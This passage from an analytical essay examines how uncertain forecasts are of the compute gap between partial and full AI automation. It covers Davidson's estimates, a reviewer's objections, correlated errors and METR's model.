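The reviewer's rule works well for firm limits, but these limits are guesses, and the largest of several guesses is likely to be too high. If three equally good guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of one OOM, the largest will be too high by 0.85 OOMs on average. Choosing the largest would also ignore the workflow barriers, which are a reason to expect a narrower gap. The reviewer's objection justifies raising the estimate above four OOMs, but probably not all the way to the highest limit.

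The reviewer thought Davidson might be underestimating the gap. But the reviewer also saw a good chance of a much faster takeoff than Davidson predicted, because a new method that his model can't represent might bring AI to full automation within a few years.

### Errors that the evidence shares

The errors in Davidson's five estimates are not independent, so combining them should reduce the uncertainty less than combining independent estimates would. His comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 and his figure for the spread of benchmarks both depend on how OpenAI's early language models behaved, and together they have half the weight in the average. Both brain estimates assume that a larger brain is like a larger model. All five estimates assume that enough compute could make up for any shortcoming of 2020 algorithms.

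Suppose, for illustration, that each estimate has a standard deviation of two OOMs. The uncertainty of their weighted average then depends on how strongly the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors | 90 percent range around 4.2 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 to 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 |

Davidson's range of one to eight is what we would expect if the estimates share most of their errors. More evidence of the same kind would hardly narrow it. Tests that don't involve brains or early language models, such as tests of paid work, could help more, but they have their own problems with definitions and extrapolation.

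### Definitions and conversion rules

Two people could agree on all the evidence and still report different gaps because they disagree about what share of tasks counts as full automation. In METR's model, raising that endpoint from 95 to 99.9 percent makes the gap 1.9 times as wide. Uncertainty about the steepness of the curve matters more, since the gap differs by a factor of 2.8 between the steepest and shallowest curves. People can also disagree about the starting point, because we can't tell from current tests whether AI has reached 20 percent.

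Converting results into effective compute adds more uncertainty. The choice between model size and lifetime learning changes the brain estimates by up to a factor of two. Correcting for better algorithms raised one estimate based on task length from 3.5 to 5.8 OOMs. Plausible rates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year, and estimates of the growth in effective compute since 2020 differ by about three OOMs across that range. METR says that one of the two main uncertainties in its forecast is how to measure algorithmic progress. The other is how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate, which is the question the gap was meant to answer.

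Forecasters would normally settle such disagreements by checking their methods against the past. The reviewer suggested starting Davidson's model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, but admitted that Davidson had probably chosen some of its inputs to fit that period. METR considered a similar check of its own model but decided it was probably impossible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Since there is no past transition from 20 percent to full automation to learn from, nobody can tell which of the eight considerations deserved the most weight.
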